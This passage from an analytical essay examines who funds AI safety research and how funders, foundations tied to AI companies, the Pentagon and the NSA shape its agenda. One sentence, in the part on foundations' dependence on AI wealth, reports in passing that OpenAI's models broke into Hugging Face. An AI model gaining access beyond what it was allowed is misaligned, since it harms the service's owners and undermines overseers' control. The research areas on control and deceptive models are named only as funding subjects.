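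FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record. Licklider ran his ARPA office in much the same way, and outsiders may again find it hard to get noticed. FAR.AI explains in *Grantmaking* that it requires nominations because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications, and it plans to open the process to everyone.

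Open calls reduce this problem, though the funder still chooses the subjects. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Anyone could apply by first submitting a 300-word outline, and grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar. The next table compares some of these choices with the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted for 2022 to mid-2024.

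| Subject | Company papers | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Favourite |
| Model organisms and similar experiments on deceptive models | 1 | Favourite |
| Robustness, including resistance to jailbreaks | 10 | Favourite |
| Interpretability | 19 | Favourite where it has a practical use |
| Unlearning | 2 | Listed |
| New kinds of AI that are safer by design | 2 | High bar for more transparent designs |
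| Harm to everyday users | Outside the count | Not listed |

Open Philanthropy filled some of the gaps that companies left, especially on control and deception. It was less keen on unfamiliar designs for AI, which companies also neglected, and its list left out harm to everyday users. Its staff admitted that the list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking of what mattered most.

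Applicants might also have to connect their project to one of the funder's two motivations: keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control, or finding safety methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. The Pentagon applied a similar test of usefulness after 1969, but for a military mission. A psychologist who studies lonely chatbot users would find the funder's test about as hard to pass as a mathematician once found it to name a military function for their work.

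In 2026 Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on how advanced AI could help or harm people in low- and middle-income countries. The money was not for building new AI tools, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Coefficient Giving has made a separate call on AI governance, with money from a fund that draws on Good Ventures and more than 20 philanthropists, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for people to found new safety organisations, and it thinks many suitable founders now work at AI companies.

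### Smaller funds and what they ask for

Other donors support narrower or quite different work. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has paid for research on the abilities of AI systems, for policy advocacy and for new subjects such as digital sentience, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a call for research on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer.

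Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, focuses more on the people who live with AI. Its *Open Call for Grants* (2026) invited American nonprofits to propose community-led projects, including ones that challenge AI that does not serve those communities. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) also describes grants to community groups, but these mostly help the groups explore how AI could strengthen their work, using any company's tools or none.

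Company grants can limit researchers' choice of tools. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The credits could let a student run an experiment that would otherwise be too expensive, but only if Tinker supports it.

| Funder | Latest sum | What the money is for | Who else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
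| Coefficient Giving, AI safety as a whole | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and building up the field | Mainly Good Ventures, with other donors |
| Coefficient Giving, health call | $10–30 million (2026) | Effects of AI on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries | – |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million (February 2026) | Alignment and control of advanced AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, public bodies |
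| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million (from 2023) | Evidence that learning systems stay safe | Open Philanthropy |
| Longview | Over $50 million (2025) | More than 50 projects on catastrophic risks, including nuclear war | Private donors |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million (2026) | Safety policy for middle powers | Run with Macroscopic Ventures |
| Humanity AI | $10 million (2026) | Community projects on education, work and culture | Several foundations |
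| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million (2026) | Community services, arts and journalism; not safety research | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 per grant, in credits | Safety of open-weight models | – |

The sums are not strictly comparable, because some are a year's giving and others are single calls. But Coefficient Giving's total is so much larger than the rest that its staff's judgement now matters more to the field than that of any other funder in the table. The health call and Humanity AI come closest to addressing the everyday harms that companies neglect. Together they are worth at most $40 million, and neither is mainly for measuring how chatbots affect their users.

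### Foundations that depend on AI companies

Much of the money that foundations expect will come from the success of AI companies. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would hold $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The company's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. A programme for early employees added three dollars for each dollar they donated.

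Little of this has to go to safety research. Anthropic intends to keep its own safety and interpretability work inside the company and use the new fund for other giving. It has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possibility. Money for that subject would be welcome, since companies have been accused of holding back bad news about it, but Anthropic, whose products may cause job losses, will wholly own the fund.

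Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' value (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

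The example supports only part of the argument. Coefficient Giving's existing money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, and OpenAI does not decide whether Redwood gets its grant. Still, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round. Chen asked roughly five people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80 percent, within two years. One relayed Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. These are only guesses, but if the companies did lose that much, safety organisations could lose several donors at once.

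A donor with AI shares also has a financial reason to avoid funding research that could lead to strict regulation. Nobody has shown that such donors do this, and some of them have long paid for work on the dangers of AI. Industrial selection may be a better comparison, and it could happen even at foundations that have no shares in AI.

Funders' interests could also shape research critical of companies. Epoch AI, which supplies many of the figures on how much computing power companies control, is due to receive $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. The Omidyar Network, which funds efforts to limit the power of large technology companies, has also supported the AI Disclosures Project, to which Strauss and colleagues belong. A foundation worried about very capable AI has reason to pay people to count chips, while one worried about corporate power has reason to pay them to count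 missing studies of harm to users. Both counts may be accurate, but readers should check them as carefully as they would check a company's.

### Pentagon contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

Military and corporate funding have also begun to overlap. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their most advanced AI to national security. The contracts are small compared with the companies' other revenue, but they made the Pentagon a customer with views on which requests the models should accept.

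Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued in March, and two courts reached different conclusions in their first rulings.

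The dispute was partly about the reliability of AI, which DARPA had been studying for years. Amodei argued that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Hegseth's department saw the dispute as a matter of authority and did not think a supplier should decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

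Under the Mansfield Amendment, researchers had to show that their work could serve a military function. In 2026 Anthropic, which already had a useful product, risked losing government business because it limited the product's military uses. Other companies could reasonably conclude that publishing a finding about unreliable weapons, or writing it into their terms of use, might be expensive. But they could also see advantages in Anthropic's position, which may have helped it recruit researchers who share its concerns.

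### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, breaks codes and protects the government's own communications. In 2026 it became involved in research it had not paid for. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

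The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to be left to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed.

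The two companies gave their own account in a joint statement published on 5 December by Anthropic (2026). Each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

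They defended such research as a way to give defenders time, and did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits companies that want to continue. Both plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

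Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The later findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, which alone may explain the secrecy, without any pressure from the NSA.

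The NSA's influence may extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If this is right, the government can affect which models outside researchers get to study, without awarding a grant or publishing a rule. VandeHei does not name the sources or the models.

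On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Cryptographers outside the companies have conflicting accounts of the request and no access to the methods. They can move to the newer standards, as the government advises, but they cannot check how serious the weaknesses in the old ones are.
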